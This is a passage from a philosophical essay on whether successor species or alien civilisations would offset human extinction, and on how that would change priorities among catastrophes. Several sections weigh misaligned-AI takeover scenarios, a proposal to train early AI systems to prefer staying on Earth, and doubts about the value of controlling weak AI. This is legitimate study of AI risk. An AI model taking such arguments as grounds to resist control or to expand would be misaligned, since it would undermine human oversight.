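Preserving something of final value doesn't usually mean making it as large as possible. Preserving Venice, for example, doesn't require extending it across Italy. A future with eight million people alive at a time would contain a thousandth as many human lives as one with eight billion, but humanity would survive just as long. Shiller's token communities might therefore preserve most of what Frick cares about, as long as they were large enough to have a thriving culture of their own. The single couple in Finneron-Burns's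 example would not be enough.

Even the length of humanity's future may not matter in itself. Handfield compares a population about the size of New York's that dies out fairly soon with one about the size of Swindon's that lasts much longer. The same number of people live in total, and their lives are equally good, so he sees no reason to prefer either history. Frick could disagree, since someone who wants to sustain a valuable thing normally wants it to last, but this would only be a reason to prolong the smaller population, not to enlarge it.

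Most of the value that Parfit saw in the distant future consists of happiness or achievement, which other beings could also have. So the loss that no successor could make up for may be much smaller than the loss that a good one could. Someone could disagree by holding that each additional human life, or each planet that humans settle, has special value because it is human. Williams's loyalty doesn't imply this, just as parents' devotion to the children they have doesn't imply wanting as many as possible.

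## How replacement changes which catastrophes matter most

If other beings could replace most of what human extinction would destroy, it matters what else survives the catastrophe. A pandemic that killed every human might spare chimpanzees, but an asteroid that killed every human would probably also kill chimpanzees and most other large animals.

### Human-only and wider catastrophes

Suppose the next century carries a 1 per cent chance of a pandemic that kills all humans but no other species, and a 0.01 per cent chance of an asteroid impact that kills all humans and all other large animals. Someone who considers only human extinction should think the pandemic is 100 times as great a danger.

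Suppose that an equally good successor has a 30 per cent chance of evolving after the pandemic and a 5 per cent chance after the asteroid. The chance that the pandemic happens and no such successor evolves is 1 per cent × 0.7, or 0.7 per cent. For the asteroid it is 0.01 per cent × 0.95, or 0.0095 per cent. The pandemic is still about 74 times as great a danger.

Even if no successor could follow the asteroid, the pandemic would remain the greater expected loss unless the chance of an equally good successor after the pandemic was more than 99 per cent. Replacement is therefore unlikely to change which of two dangers is worse when one is far more probable than the other. It matters more when they are about equally likely, because which is worse then depends on the size of each loss.

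Let *s* be the chance that a successor appears after the pandemic, and *r* its relative value. If nothing follows the asteroid, and we ignore delay, the formula for the loss implies that the asteroid is 1/(1 − *s* × *r*) times as bad as the pandemic. The table shows this ratio for some values of *s* and *r*.

| Chance of a successor after the pandemic | Successor as good as us | Half as good | A tenth as good | Harmful (*r* = −0.5) |
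|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.3 | 1.05 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

If successors are worth as much as we are, an asteroid that prevents them from evolving is ten times as bad as a human extinction that leaves a 90 per cent chance of a successor. If they are worth a tenth as much, the asteroid is only about 1.1 times as bad. If they would do more harm than good, the asteroid is the smaller loss.

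The chance of a successor may also differ little between the two catastrophes. In the earlier example with one hard step to repeat, the chance is 9.5 per cent after the pandemic and 8.9 per cent after the asteroid, so the asteroid is less than 1 per cent worse. If the asteroid also destroys something that was hard to evolve, it is about 10 per cent worse.

The distinction has a large effect only if intelligence evolves again fairly easily. But if blind evolution can produce intelligence easily, engineers may also find it easier to build. Evidence that a successor species is likely would then make a pandemic seem less bad and dangerous AI seem more likely.

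Killing every human is also harder than killing every other animal of our size. The 80 million survivors of Parfit's lesser war would outnumber the people of the Roman Empire, and they would still know how to farm. People can store food and produce some of it without sunlight. An asteroid that killed everyone might therefore have to be much more destructive than the one that killed the dinosaurs, and would leave less life from which a replacement could evolve. A disease that infects only humans is the clearest example of a catastrophe that would spare other life.

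### Catastrophes that spread beyond Earth

Aliens would make the difference between the pandemic and the asteroid matter less, because neither catastrophe would stop them from settling the space people left empty. Suppose humanity's future is worth 1,000 units, aliens would recover 84 per cent of it, and a new species from Earth has a 10 per cent chance of recovering the rest. If the aliens and the new species do as well as people would, the expected loss is 144 units from the pandemic and 160 from the asteroid.

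If an AI killed everyone, took all the space and created nothing of value, the full 1,000 units would be lost, over six times the loss from the asteroid. If aliens would recover only 30 per cent, the loss from the asteroid would be 700 units and the AI would be only about 1.4 times as bad.

A catastrophe that kills nobody could still prevent a successor. Suppose a world government permanently confined people to Earth, where they lived well but produced only a millionth of the value they would have produced by settling space. If there are no aliens, and extinction would leave a 10 per cent chance of another species settling space as successfully as people could have, then on the total view confinement would be a greater loss than extinction. Few people would believe this about a world where everyone was content, and anyone who rejects it must think something besides the total matters.

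### Riché's case for changing priorities

Riché concludes that people who care mainly about the distant future may be giving too much weight to preventing extinction. He multiplies the 84 per cent of resources that others would recover by 90 per cent, his figure for their relative value, and gets about 75 per cent. If he is right, extinction would remove only about a quarter of the value of humanity's future.

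The 84 per cent comes from uncertain models, but the 90 per cent is a guess. Riché thinks 95 to 99 per cent is more likely, and chose a lower figure to be cautious. He gives an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 25 and 200 per cent. Other civilisations would recover only 21 per cent of the value at the bottom of that range and 168 per cent at the top, in which case human extinction would leave the universe better off. The 75 per cent figure is therefore useful mainly for showing what would follow if other civilisations were about as good as ours.

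Suppose that any civilisation from Earth that spreads through space is equally likely to be worth 1,000 units or, if a misaligned AI controls it, nothing. On average it is worth 500 units. If nobody from Earth spreads, others produce 75 per cent of that average, or 375 units. The table shows the gain from three kinds of success.

| Success | Gain if space would otherwise stay empty | Gain if others would recover 75% |
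|---|---|---|
| Preventing an extinction that leaves room for others | 500 | 125 |
| Keeping a worthless AI from expanding | 0 | 375 |
| Making a worthless expansion a good one | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If another species would replace the one lost, preventing extinction loses three-quarters of its long-term value, while keeping a misaligned AI on Earth becomes worthwhile because it leaves space for someone else. Making an expansion go well is the best of the three with or without replacement.

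In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché accordingly suggests giving less priority to the risks of nuclear and biological weapons, and more to making sure that any civilisation we send into space has good values. He also suggests training early AI systems to prefer not to settle space. People could remove this preference later if the systems proved willing to accept correction.

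If people failed to give an AI the goals they intended, they might also fail to give it a lasting wish to stay on Earth. The proposed training would help only if this preference survived when others did not. That is possible, but nobody has shown it to be likely.

Riché speculates that work on controlling early AI systems could do harm in the long run, though he thinks this unlikely. An early AI might be able to kill everyone but be too weak to survive for long or leave the planet, in which case others could still use the space. If people controlled the weak system but lost control of a stronger one, the stronger one might take that space too. But stopping the weak system would also give people more time to learn how to control the stronger one.

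The table leaves out how difficult each success would be. If preventing a deadly pandemic were ten times as easy as making a worthless expansion good, prevention would be the better use of effort even at 125 units.

MacAskill and Ord disagree about how likely others are to follow us. Riché quotes MacAskill as saying that one could reasonably put the chance of another technological species on Earth and the chance of aliens settling our part of space at 90 per cent each. If these chances were independent, there would be a 1 per cent chance that nobody followed us. MacAskill infers that preventing extinction might change how the resources of space are used, but not whether they are used. Ord replied that he thinks we are more likely to be alone in the part of the universe we can affect, though he considers the alternative plausible enough to study.

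### Whether to take greater risks

If replacement would make extinction less bad, it would also make gambles that risk extinction more attractive. Suppose a cautious policy guarantees a future worth 100 units, and a bold one has an even chance of producing a future worth 180 units or causing extinction. If space would stay empty after our extinction, the bold policy is worth 90 units on average, so the cautious one is better. If others would produce 60 units after our extinction, the bold policy is worth 120 on average, so it is better.

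The writer Maxwell Tabarrok, whom Riché quotes, argues that if there were evidence of many other civilisations, anyone who cares equally about humans, animals and aliens should focus less on protecting humanity from every possible danger and be more willing to accept risk for a better average result. He grants that it is fair to assume such civilisations are rare until there is evidence that they aren't.

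Tabarrok's argument conflicts with maxipok, Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximise the chance of an "okay" outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. The rule makes most sense if futures are either very good or nearly worthless, because avoiding disaster then secures most of the value. Forethought gives two other reasons to doubt that futures split so sharply. Different groups may divide the future's resources among themselves, with mixed results, and the claim of a sharp split depends on moral and factual assumptions that could easily be wrong.

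Other civilisations can also make it more acceptable to risk ours, even if none would replace it. A farmer whose family depends on one field should be careful about trying an untested seed, but a cooperative with a thousand fields can try it in one, because most of the harvest is safe even if that field fails and nobody replants it. Similarly, if the universe contains many flourishing civilisations, someone who dislikes risking everything has less reason to refuse a gamble with ours.

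The chance that aliens would replace us makes our extinction matter less only if the catastrophe doesn't harm them too. An engineered disease that killed all humans would leave aliens unharmed, but an AI that spread through space might destroy them or take planets they would have settled. The existence of other civilisations therefore makes taking risks with biotechnology more acceptable, but could make taking risks with AI less acceptable.

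We also can't be sure that other civilisations will survive by being more careful than we are. If each expects another to replace it, many may take the same risk. If ten civilisations each had an independent 50% chance of dying out, the chance of all ten dying out would be about one in a thousand. But if they all relied on the same mistaken idea about how to control AI, they might all die out.

### Leaving information for a later civilisation

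People could also try to improve a successor's prospects in advance. Paul Christiano asks whether we could send any message to people in 1700 that would have made history likely to go better (Wiblin and Harris, 2019). If so, there may also be something worth telling a species that evolves millions of years after us. But such messages could do harm, because knowledge that helps a civilisation develop faster may also help it build dangerous weapons sooner.

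The message would also have to survive and be understood. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that published the interview, points out that anything left on the Earth's surface soon ends up far underground. Another species would not know our languages and might share few of our concepts.

In *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity’s Data on the Moon*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) propose burying an archive on the Moon for a civilisation that might appear on Earth in about 100 million years. The Moon's surface changes much more slowly than the Earth's, but small meteorites would probably destroy an exposed lander within tens of millions of years, so the archive should be at least a metre or two deep. It would contain human DNA, a guide to our languages, and at least 100 gigabytes of science and culture.

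The most useful part might be an account of what killed us. People may not know this until the last few days, so Turchin and Denkenberger want a recorder on the Moon to keep receiving news from Earth until the broadcasts stop. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022) suggests that a detailed history of the disaster could also help human survivors, by making the civilisation they rebuild more careful than ours.

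The successor would need to find the warning before it faced the same danger. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest marking the place with a figure made of craters on the Moon. Each crater would have to be about 500 metres across to be visible through a telescope like those of the early twentieth century, and making one would take a nuclear weapon or a projectile weighing many thousands of tons. Much smaller craters would be cheaper, but the new species would probably not see them until it had spacecraft, and by then it might also have nuclear weapons.

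Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that adding a kilogram of data to a planned Moon landing would cost around a million dollars, but they think a single such message has only a minuscule chance of leading to humanity's return. Several groups have started such projects anyway. The Arch Mission Foundation told Scientific American that it wants to create a lunar library that will last for millions or billions of years. Astronomy's *How the Moon can save Earth* reports that a data store reached the Moon in February 2024 aboard the lander Odysseus, which came down on its side.

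*Sending a message to the future* summarises Christiano's (2018) rough estimate that spending about $10 million on a message to a successor species could make extinctions not caused by AI about 1/300 less bad. If such extinctions had a 1 per cent chance of happening, this would be worth as much as reducing that chance by about one in 30,000. An invented example gives a benefit of roughly that size. Suppose a successor has a 30 per cent chance of evolving, a 10 per cent chance of finding the message in time, and a 5 percentage point better chance of lasting if it does. The message then adds 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.15 per cent, of the value of a successful future. But each of those three inputs could easily be ten times too high.

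Turchin and Denkenberger also hope that the successor would use our DNA and records to recreate humans in return for the warning. The successor could take the warning and do nothing in return, since no humans would be left to enforce the bargain. Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that recreating humans would add comparatively little if another civilisation could already settle the galaxy. But for someone who values humanity itself, even a small community of recreated people might restore much of what no successor could supply.

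### The people alive now

A successor species would not help the people killed in a catastrophe. Riché accepts that the short-term reasons for preventing nuclear war and pandemics would remain even if their long-term importance fell. With eight billion people alive, reducing the chance of a deadly pandemic from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent would save 800,000 lives on average, whatever species, if any, would replace us.
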